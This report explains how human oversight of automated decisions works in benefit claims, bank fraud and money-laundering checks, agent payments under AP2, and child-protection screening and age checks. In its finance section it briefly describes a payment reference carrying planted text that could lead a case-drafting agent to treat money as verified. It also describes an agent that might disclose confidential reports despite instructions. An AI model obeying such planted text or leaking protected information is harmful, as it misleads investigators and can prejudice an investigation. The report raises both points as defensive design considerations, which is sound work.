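A caseworker makes the decision and writes down the reason. Reviewers often accept bad recommendations, so she should see the records before any suggestion from the agent. As with security alerts, the agency should limit notices to what its staff can handle. Otherwise managers would be tempted to clear the backlog by letting the software decide, as Australia did.

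#### Paying while the question is open

The disputed month is already over, so stopping this month's payment wouldn't prevent the suspected overpayment. It would only collect the money before anyone had decided that she owed it. The case for stopping is stronger if the earnings might be continuing. Suppose 1,000 claimants have a mismatch like hers, 600 of them really do have undeclared earnings of €600 a month, and review takes a month:

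```
overpaid if payments continue  = 600 × €300 = €180,000
withheld if all payments stop  = 400 × €900 + 600 × €600 = €720,000
```

The second figure counts only money that people were entitled to, since even the 600 with earnings should have received €600 each. The agency can recover most of the €180,000 later in instalments, but a tenant evicted in the meantime can't get her flat back so easily. Payment should therefore continue until the decision and, if she appeals promptly, until the appeal ends.

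Suspected identity theft calls for an exception, because the money might go to a thief. If someone has just changed a recipient's bank details, the agency can pay into the last account it verified while it contacts the recipient.

#### Appeals and linked records

A different official should hear the appeal, with the power to change the result and access to the same file as the claimant. That file needs to include the version number of the matching rule, so that if the appeal shows the rule is wrong, for example because it counts late pay in the wrong month, the agency can find every other case decided under that version. The agency should then have to stop using the rule and reopen those cases without waiting for complaints. Australia's benefits department had no such duty when a tribunal rejected income averaging.

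More people may appeal in future because AI tools make appeals easy to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of such tools causing a surge in demand. It cites German social courts that largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the extra appeals may be weak, but others will come from people who would previously have given up. Fees are among the fastest ways to reduce the number of appeals, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that they often make access less equal. Fees would also be hard to justify at an agency that itself uses software to question thousands of claims.

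When the woman wins, the caseworker corrects her claim, but other systems may already have received the flag. The debt office may have added €300 to her account, the tax office may have held back a refund, and a fraud classifier may have raised her score. Each flag therefore needs its own identifier and a list of every system that received it. The agent sends a correction to each system on the list, asks for confirmation, and checks a month later that no backup or nightly data transfer has restored the old entry. The agency must also remove her case from any training data that labels it as fraud, and repay whatever another office collected.

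## How is oversight designed in finance?

Banks generally let software stop a suspicious payment by itself, but a person decides whether to report a customer for suspected money laundering. Because the law often forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, the customer can't offer an innocent explanation, as a benefit claimant could in an appeal. The bank's reviewers have to look for one themselves.

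### Four uses and the people they can harm

| Use | Usual system | Harm from a miss | Harm from a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a new customer's identity | Classifier that compares a face with a document | A criminal opens an account in someone else's name, and she has to disprove the debts | A genuine applicant has no account for her wages |
| Detecting payment fraud | Classifier, often with fixed rules | The payer loses money, or her bank does if it must refund her | A rent payment arrives late |
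| Investigating suspected money laundering | Fixed rules and classifiers; an agent may prepare the case file | Victims of the underlying crime, such as fraud or trafficking, see it continue | A customer loses access to her money and may not learn why |
| Paying on a customer's behalf | AI agent, with fixed rules that check its limits | A payment she didn't want goes through | A valid purchase fails, and the last train ticket sells out |

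Customers complain to their bank both when it misses a fraudulent payment and when it wrongly blocks a legitimate one. Banks get few useful complaints about their errors in detecting money laundering, because a trafficker's victim doesn't know which bank held the money, and a customer wrongly suspected of laundering doesn't know what she needs to disprove.

A card payment needs an answer within seconds, while a money-laundering file can usually wait for someone to read it. In *The Mills Review*, a study for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expects parts of the fraud response to run at machine speed by 2030, with people setting limits and making the most consequential decisions. He warns that poorly tested automation could overwhelm teams with alerts they can't act on and still miss new kinds of crime.

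### From a transaction to a report

Suppose a self-employed decorator in the UK usually receives a few hundred pounds at a time. One week, a stranger sends her three transfers of £3,000, and the day after the last one she sends £8,500 to a company abroad. A fixed rule flags money that leaves soon after it arrives, a classifier scores the pattern at 0.91, and an alert enters the queue.

An agent then prepares the case file. It collects a year of her transactions, the occupation she gave when she opened the account, earlier alerts and public records on the foreign company. Banks already use similar tools. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes one at OCBC Bank that reads documents about the source of a customer's wealth and drafts a memo. People review its work at critical points, and designated reviewers validate the result.

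In the decorator's case, the agent should be able to read her account and save a draft, but not restrict the account, file a report or send messages. Each statement in the draft should link to the record behind it, because an invented detail could end up in a police database that she will never see. The agent also reads text written by strangers, because the sender of a transfer writes its reference. In Europe's SEPA transfers, the reference can be up to 140 characters, enough for a false instruction to treat the money as verified.

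An analyst reads the transactions and then the draft. If she finds the transactions suspicious, she passes the case to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to report it. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, suspicion is enough for a report, and the courts have interpreted suspicion as a possibility that is more than fanciful, so a report is far from a finding of guilt. The bank shouldn't treat a high score alone as suspicion, because the officer has to consider what else might explain the transfers.

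The report goes to the National Crime Agency (NCA). If the bank still holds the suspicious money, it can ask the NCA for consent to carry out the payment. The NCA has seven working days to refuse, and the bank may treat silence as consent. A refusal blocks the payment for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that period.

### When the bank can't explain

Bank staff in the UK commit an offence called tipping off if they disclose a suspicious activity report in a way that is likely to prejudice an investigation. US banks may not tell anyone involved in a reported transaction that the report exists. A launderer who knew about the report could move the money and destroy records, but the restrictions also apply when the customer has done nothing wrong.

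The rules let banks tell customers more when they suspect fraud, because the customer may be the victim and her answer can help. UK banks can delay a suspect payment by up to 72 hours, and they normally have to tell the payer why. They must also give 90 days' notice before closing an account, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026), though there are exceptions for suspected crime.

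Secrecy also affects what each agent may read. Suppose the bank's customer-service agent has access to the alert queue, and the decorator asks it why her account is blocked. An honest answer could prejudice an investigation. The bank should therefore deny that agent access to alerts and reports, since it might reveal them even if instructed not to.

The decorator can't respond to the suspicion herself, so a second reviewer should look for an innocent explanation before reading the agent's conclusion. For example, she may have sold her van to a buyer whose bank limited transfers to £3,000, then paid a foreign dealer for a newer one. The bank can ask her ordinary questions about the source of the money as long as it doesn't reveal the report.

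The reviewer should also consider whether the bank can legally hold only the one payment and leave the decorator money for rent and food. Every restriction needs a review date, or it may stay in place because nobody looks at it again. The file must be complete enough for an ombudsman or a judge, who may be able to examine evidence the decorator can't see. If her explanation holds up, the bank should lift the restriction and correct the label on her case, so that her next payment for a van doesn't set off the same alert.

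### How often alerts lead anywhere

Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities further investigated only about 10% of the suspicious transaction reports they collected. Authorities are short of staff and a report can become useful years later, so a lack of investigation doesn't show that the person reported was innocent.

Most alerts do not lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their alerts in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If both rates applied everywhere, about one alert in 625 would have led to a follow-up that the bank knew of. The institute wants lighter reporting rules, so it had a reason to publicise low figures. The survey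 also predates AI agents.

Agents could make the problem worse. According to Mills, drafting reports is one of the steps that will limit the system as alerts multiply. If agents remove that limit, banks may send more reports, because regulators punish a bank for missing a launderer much more readily than for reporting an innocent customer. A bank should therefore judge its agent by the errors reviewers find in its files and how often authorities use the reports, not by how many files it completes.

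The data used to train a classifier has a related weakness. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) used records from DNB, Norway's largest bank, in their peer-reviewed study *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning*. Their classifier outperformed the bank's existing method, and they found that leaving out alerts that staff had investigated and dismissed could weaken the results. But because the bank rarely finds out which transactions were really money laundering, the classifier learned to predict which ones staff would report. If staff had been too suspicious of cash businesses, the classifier would probably have learned the same bias.

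### How an agent gets permission to pay

When an AI agent makes a payment, the customer wants the payment but may not be there to approve it. Mills reports that Alipay, a Chinese payment service, processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026. The UK has no registry of companies that operate agents, so a bank can't reliably tell a genuine agent's request from an impersonator's.

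Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to give banks and shops proof of what the customer allowed. Delegated tokens state which service an agent may use, while AP2 deals with the individual purchase. Suppose a customer wants a washing machine. Her agent drafts a mandate, and a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model behind it, shows it to her and collects her signature:

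```
buy:        one washing machine, at most 60 cm wide
from:       any of three named shops
total:      no more than £300, including delivery
valid until: Friday, 18:00
usable by:  this agent's key only
```

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this an open mandate, because no specific purchase exists yet. It consists of a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the credential provider, which supplies her card or account details. Each company receives only the limits it needs to check.

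When the agent finds a machine, the shop sends it a signed statement of the item and the price. The agent signs a closed mandate for that checkout and presents it along with the customer's open mandate. The credential provider checks the payment limits and releases a payment credential. The shop then checks the purchase limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse. AP2 requires ordinary code to run these checks, because the agent itself could be an attacker.

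The mandate protects the customer only where someone has turned her wishes into a limit that code can test. A shop can check a width of 60 cm, but it can't check "quiet" until somebody defines it in decibels. If the agent misunderstood her and wrote 70 cm, the mandate will enforce that width unless she notices the mistake on the screen.

The payment mandate can also show the customer's bank that an agent is involved, according to PayPal's developer guide to an earlier version. A fraud classifier could otherwise flag the agent's purchase as fraud because it doesn't match how she shops.

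### When a purchase exceeds its mandate

Suppose the agent chooses a machine for £290 and overlooks a £50 delivery charge. The total of £340 is £40 over the limit. If the checks work, the credential provider refuses, and the customer loses at most the offer.

The payment could still go through if the credential provider's software fails to enforce the limit and the shop doesn't catch the error. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misused her card details, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Her signed limit is good evidence that she never consented to £340. But she did authorise the agent to buy a washing machine, and the bank might argue that the agent acted for her.

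A second rule could help her. It lets a customer reclaim a payment within eight weeks if it went through the shop, she hadn't agreed an exact amount, and it was more than she could reasonably have expected. The usual example is a hotel that adds charges after checkout. Someone who set a limit of £300 has a strong argument that she didn't expect £340.

She would therefore probably get her money back and have to return the machine, but no rule written for agents guarantees this. Mills notes that the payments rulebook assumes that a human approves payments. A&O Shearman reports that the UK Treasury has consulted the industry on how rules on consent, authentication and liability should change. The consultation closed in October 2026.

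The bank would then want to recover its loss from whoever failed to enforce the limit. The mandates and receipts show what each company saw and accepted, so they should help identify the check that failed. AP2's designers say it aims to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. Contracts and card-network rules would still have to settle who pays, how long companies must keep the records, and how anyone retrieves them, because AP2 doesn't cover these questions.

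The same evidence can work against the customer. If the agent buys a £280 washing machine that meets every limit but can't wash wool, the mandate proves that she authorised it. UK consumer law usually lets her cancel an online purchase within 14 days, though she might have to pay for the return. She couldn't cancel a train ticket for the wrong day under that rule.

An agent could also use one mandate at two shops and spend up to £600. AP2 forbids this unless the first attempt has been refused, but the rule applies to the agent, which the protocol otherwise treats as untrustworthy. Neither shop sees the other's sale, but the credential provider sees both requests, so it is best placed to count them and refuse the second.

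Mills expects firms to demand their own confirmation from the customer at each step if they can't tell who would bear such losses. The customer would then have to approve every purchase again, which causes fatigue, and the agent would save her little time.

### What financial supervisors require

| | UK | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Mills Review, July 2026 | Guidelines on AI risk management, October 2026 | Guidance on model risk, April 2026 |
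| Covers agents? | Yes | Yes | No |
| In force? | No, it makes recommendations to the FCA | In stages, from October 2027 and October 2028 | Yes, but sets no enforceable standards |

In the UK, firms' existing duties cover their use of AI agents because the duties don't depend on the technology. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas, whether a person or an agent causes them. Mills judges that the regime works well when AI recommends and people decide, but is harder to apply when people only authorise actions that AI has prepared. When people only monitor an agent, a manager may be unable to show that anyone had meaningful control. Firms told Mills they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable step.

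The FCA has since planned a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November the FCA published guidance for firms and technology companies. Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). A product may need authorisation at launch or come within the rules later as it evolves, so companies need to keep checking whether the rules apply. The FCA also gave examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

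The guidelines from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Each institution must keep an inventory of its AI that lists approved uses, training data and the people accountable. It must also treat an agent's autonomy as a risk factor and apply stricter controls to uses such as credit decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The expectations on testing, monitoring and human control follow a year after those on the inventory and risk assessments.

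A bank in Singapore also remains accountable for AI that it buys. If it can't reduce the risk of a vendor's agent to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the agent. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. MAS can start from its July 2026 white paper, written with industry, which proposes a framework for agents that carry out financial tasks (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026).

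In the US, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If the decorator had banked in the US, the guidance would cover the classifier that scored her transfers, but not the rule that flagged them or the agent that wrote her case file. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

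US banks must still run an anti-money-laundering programme, so their agents aren't free of all supervision. But the OCC states that ignoring the model guidance won't lead to supervisory criticism, and considers it most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators plan to request information on how banks use AI, including agents. Until they issue firmer guidance, a US bank could reasonably keep an inventory like Singapore's, which would at least show which agents can access customers' accounts.

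### Credit scores, fraud scores and the EU's exception

Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a lender will have to assess how its credit-scoring system affects people's fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the system played in the decision. The Act makes an exception for fraud detection, so neither of these requirements applies to a system that only detects fraud. Software that detects money laundering isn't on the high-risk list either, unless it also has a use that is.

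The GDPR may still protect the customer, because under the SCHUFA ruling a score can itself count as an automated decision. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency outlined its method, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned that this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to.

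The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores if banks close nearly every account it flags. However, the GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions, and its preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example, so the result could differ between countries.

A later ruling suggests how to reconcile explanation with secrecy. In 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to show that information to a court or data-protection authority, which would decide what she could see. A similar procedure could let someone outside the bank test a suspicion of money laundering without alerting the customer.

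The main argument for the fraud exception is speed. Criminals change their methods constantly, and a developer who had to repeat a formal assessment after every major update would fall behind them. Missed fraud may also wipe out a customer's savings, while most false positives lead only to a phone call. The AI Act would also duplicate some of the work of financial regulators, who already supervise banks.

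But the exception is based on a system's purpose, even though the harm depends on what the bank does with the result. A blocked card payment is usually a nuisance, but a closed account or an entry in a shared fraud database is much worse. The UK fraud-prevention service Cifas, for example, can keep an entry for six years, and other lenders can see it. The exception also gives lenders a reason to describe a doubtful applicant as a fraud risk instead of a credit risk, though the applicant is refused the loan either way. The high-risk duties would also reveal little to criminals, since most of the detailed information goes to regulators and the bank that uses the system.

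A narrower exception would answer most of these objections. It could cover systems that delay or refuse a single payment, but not those whose scores lead a bank to close an account, reject an applicant or share its suspicion with others. Banks could still block payments on a stolen card within seconds, and a customer whose account was closed would have the same protection as one refused a loan.

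## How is oversight designed in child protection?

In child protection, software usually finds or ranks the cases, and trained people decide whether to investigate a suspected abuser or a family. Age checks are the main exception, because if an account seems to belong to a child, a platform can restrict it without asking anyone first. A missed case can leave a child with an abuser, and a false alarm can send police or social workers to an innocent parent's home.

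The main systems in child protection use classifiers or compare files with a fixed list, and are not AI agents. Platforms use both methods to find abuse images. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT and the risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports about families are both classifiers that trigger a fixed rule. An agent could prepare case files for any of these systems, as agents already do in banks, but the evidence on errors comes from systems without agents.

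### From a flagged image to a police report

Suppose a man uploads 40 photographs to a cloud storage service. The service calculates a hash of each one, which is a short string that identifies the file, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Because any edit changes an ordinary hash, services also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

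A hash match means that somebody has already judged almost the same image. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects these reports in the United States, review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

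Matching can't find pictures that nobody has reviewed, which include most pictures of ongoing abuse. To find those, a platform needs a classifier that estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse. Other classifiers score conversations for signs of grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to abuse or blackmail the child. They might look for requests for photographs, secrecy or a move to another app. Both kinds of classifier assess material that nobody has checked, so their results need human review more than matches do.

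AI image generators add to the supply of new abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

If one of the man's photographs matches the list, a moderator at the storage company may look at it before the company reports him, although some companies report matches without opening them. US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material, online enticement and child sex trafficking once they know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Whether a moderator opened the file can matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported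 because of a hash match but that no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have taken the opposite view.

NCMEC's staff then label new images with details such as the child's estimated age and any violence, work out where the offence happened, and pass the report to the police there. The police still have to identify the person behind the account. In the UK, reports go to the National Crime Agency, which receives about 1,700 a week. The agency and its policing partners arrest about 1,000 suspects a month and have safeguarded about 1,200 children, according to its *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*.

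Some reports can't wait in the queue. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about 145 a day, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It found them through companies' notifications, its own alerts and manual review of chats and files. They made up about one report in 400, so a long queue of poor reports can delay help for a child in danger.

### What 21 million reports contain

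NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 99% of them from companies. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos in these reports were unique. Hash matching recognises files that staff have already labelled, which spares them from viewing the same abuse again and leaves more time for new images.

In more than 10% of the companies' reports, NCMEC couldn't tell where the offence had happened. Federal police can still read these reports, but NCMEC can't send them to a local force. NCMEC names 12 companies that had this problem in more than half of their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Grindr, X.AI and Zoom. It says Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

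Counts of reports are also a poor measure of abuse. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million in 2025, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%, partly because a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report both. The figures for generative AI are even harder to interpret. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting possible abuse images in data for training AI models, and none of those reports contained information police could act on.

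The research institute Childlight puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000, which is about the total without Amazon's reports. Its researchers caution that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). A regulator who judged platforms by the number of reports they file would have counted Amazon's unusable reports as a success. A better measure, as with banks' reports of suspected money laundering, is how often the authorities can use the reports.

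### False accusations and private messages

A missed case can be fatal. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion in 2025, in which offenders typically trick teenage boys into sending a sexual image and then demand money. It knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who have killed themselves after becoming victims. Missed images also prolong the harm to past victims. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC.

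False accusations can do lasting damage too. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, a classifier flagged them, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of email and photographs. The *New York Times* reported the case in 2022.

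Google's reviewers had looked at the pictures but apparently had not considered why they were taken. A moderator who could see the message to the clinic would have understood the case better, but would also have read a family's medical correspondence. A sensible compromise is to let the account holder give this context to a different reviewer on appeal. The company should also preserve his data while the police investigate, and reconsider closing his account if they clear him. If the company suspects grooming, it may have to delay telling the account holder until the police have made the child safe and secured the evidence.

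Most of the political dispute concerns end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message, so a platform that uses it can't check messages on its own servers. The National Crime Agency lists the spread of this encryption among the developments that have brought child safeguarding to "a critical level". Victims also have a privacy interest in stopping strangers from exchanging pictures of their abuse.

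In 2021, Apple proposed checking photographs on the user's phone, before they reached iCloud, against hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Its staff would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that a government could force Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as images from a protest, and that users couldn't inspect it. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Opponents of scanning also point out that encryption protects children, for example from a violent parent who wants to read their messages.

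Matching known images is easier to justify than running a classifier over everyone's conversations. If a service carried a billion messages a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000, reviewers would receive 10,000 innocent messages daily, some from teenagers writing to each other about sex. Matching would expose far fewer innocent people's messages to reviewers, but it would miss grooming and new images, the cases in which a child is most likely to be in current danger.

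Some tools avoid the conflict by letting the child start the process. Through NCMEC's Take It Down service, people can request the removal of explicit images taken before they turned 18, and participating platforms then look for the images' hashes. NCMEC received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025. The service can't help a child who is too young or frightened to use it.

### Three ways to check a user's age

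A document check reads the date of birth from an identity card and usually compares the photograph with a live selfie. It is precise, but it reveals who the user is and excludes people without documents. Facial estimation uses a classifier to guess age from a selfie, without needing a name. Behavioural inference estimates age from signals such as when someone is online and what they discuss. Users don't have to submit anything, but the platform has to analyse everyone's activity.

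Facial estimates are least useful close to the legal limit. NIST tested six products in 2024, and the best had an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years:

```
standard deviation = average error × √(π/2) = 3.1 × 1.25 ≈ 3.9
```

The chance of passing a check for adults would then be:

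| True age | Must look at least 18 | Must look at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

Requiring users to look at least 25 keeps out nearly all children but sends 90% of 20-year-olds to another check, usually of a document. The privacy benefit of facial age estimation therefore goes mainly to older adults.

Age-estimation systems may be more accurate for teenagers than NIST's average suggests. In June 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported early results from a government-commissioned trial in which face scans estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. Under the same assumption about errors, about one in six people who had just turned 15 would still pass as 16.

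### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). The system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and the age of her account. If it predicts that she may be under 18, her account moves to a teen version that limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. This can happen even if she gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up.

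OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how an adult can appeal being placed in the teen version. When an updated prediction moves her account there, she gets an email and a prompt and can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. To leave the teen version, she verifies her age through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives her date of birth or an estimated age but not the images, and it stops predicting her age once she has verified it.

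Putting an adult in teen mode does fairly little harm and is easy to reverse, so automatic action is reasonable. But the adult has to give up more data to correct a mistake she didn't make. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* raises the same objection.

OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance that its age predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million children. The figure comes from OpenAI's internal results, not an independent test, and the system may have improved since. It also doesn't measure how many adults are wrongly placed in teen mode.

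Appeals can't reveal the 12%, because a child whom the system mistakes for an adult gets no notice and has little reason to complain. OpenAI would need to test the system regularly on users whose ages the company knows. These tests require data about children, so they should be small and use volunteers whose parents agree.

### Age limits in Australia and the UK

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A platform that fails to can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Platforms may not make government identity documents the only way to prove age.

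In January 2026, the Australian government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. One child can have several accounts, and the figure doesn't measure how many children stayed or opened new accounts. Reddit had challenged the law in Australia's High Court the month before, arguing among other things that it burdens political communication. Supporters say that parents can't resist the platforms alone. Critics reply that the ban cuts isolated teenagers off from support and may push them towards services with weaker moderation.

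Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, though it sets no general age limit for social media. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Demand for virtual private networks, which can make a British user appear to be abroad, rose sharply when the rule took effect.

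Appealing an age decision can expose people's identity documents. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had breached a customer-service supplier's systems and may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the supplier had used to review age appeals. Persona's seven-day limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A safer design has the checking company confirm only that someone is over the age limit, so the platform never learns their name or date of birth.

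### How Allegheny County screens reports about families

When someone calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, staff must investigate any allegation that meets Pennsylvania's legal definition of abuse. Most calls concern neglect. For those, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The county investigates about 44% of these calls.

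Since August 2016, the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a classifier. It estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the model uses earlier referrals and birth, court and jail records, but not race. It scores every child in the home from 1 to 20, and the screener normally sees only the highest score.

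Fixed rules apply at both ends of the scale. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and an investigation follows unless a supervisor decides otherwise. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a notice recommends no investigation, but staff may still order one. The investigators who visit the family don't see the score, so it can't directly influence what they conclude.

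### What staff did when the score was wrong

A software fault made possible a rare test of human oversight in practice. For part of the tool's early deployment, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of a family's records, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. The data covered 11,802 referrals up to December 2017.

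Screeners were good at noticing danger that the tool had underestimated. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals they looked into, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners had probably recognised real problems.

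Staff corrected false alarms less reliably. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool labelled as mandatory to investigate, and still investigated 57% of those it had labelled this way by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear correction of overestimates. What the caller said may have justified investigating some of the overestimated referrals, but other families were probably investigated unnecessarily.

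Several conditions helped the staff. They could open the original records, which still showed the correct history, they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and most of the errors were small. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions, so they can't say which mattered most. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than did those of colleagues who had worked without the tool. As those colleagues leave, the county may lose the people most likely to notice future faults.

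### Racial disparities

Critics feared that the tool would reproduce past discrimination, and that the county might one day let it decide alone to save money. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, compared with 9 points in the staff's decisions.

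The county then supplied corrected data, and the team repeated its work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the new results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
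| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Stapleton and colleagues' figures for the mandatory label show how much the gap depends on the threshold, though the team did not present the second row as a policy. Relying on the tool alone at a threshold of 15 would also have led to investigations of many more children of both races than staff decisions did. The corrected data also made the tool alone seem slightly less accurate than staff using it (48.4% against 50.4%), when it had first seemed more accurate (51.0% against 46.5%). The team therefore withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

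In interviews, most screeners said they had not set out to reduce disparities. They read records to understand the present situation instead of counting each entry against the family. One checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and disregarded an old prison term, according to a post about the study by the research group GroupLens (2022).

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to work without people. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, mainly among high-risk referrals. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months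 by nearly half, or about 1.7 points.

Both findings can be true, because the tool may have made staff more consistent while they still produced a smaller gap than the tool alone would have. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the data that Stapleton and colleagues used, the gap fell by only 0.7 points, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change. The 2026 study has three authors, two of whom also helped to develop the tool. It measured errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions.

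A field experiment gives some independent support. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomized child-protection workers' access to a different risk score and found that access reduced racial disparities among low-scoring children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access also reduced hospital visits for injuries, but they note that only 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black.

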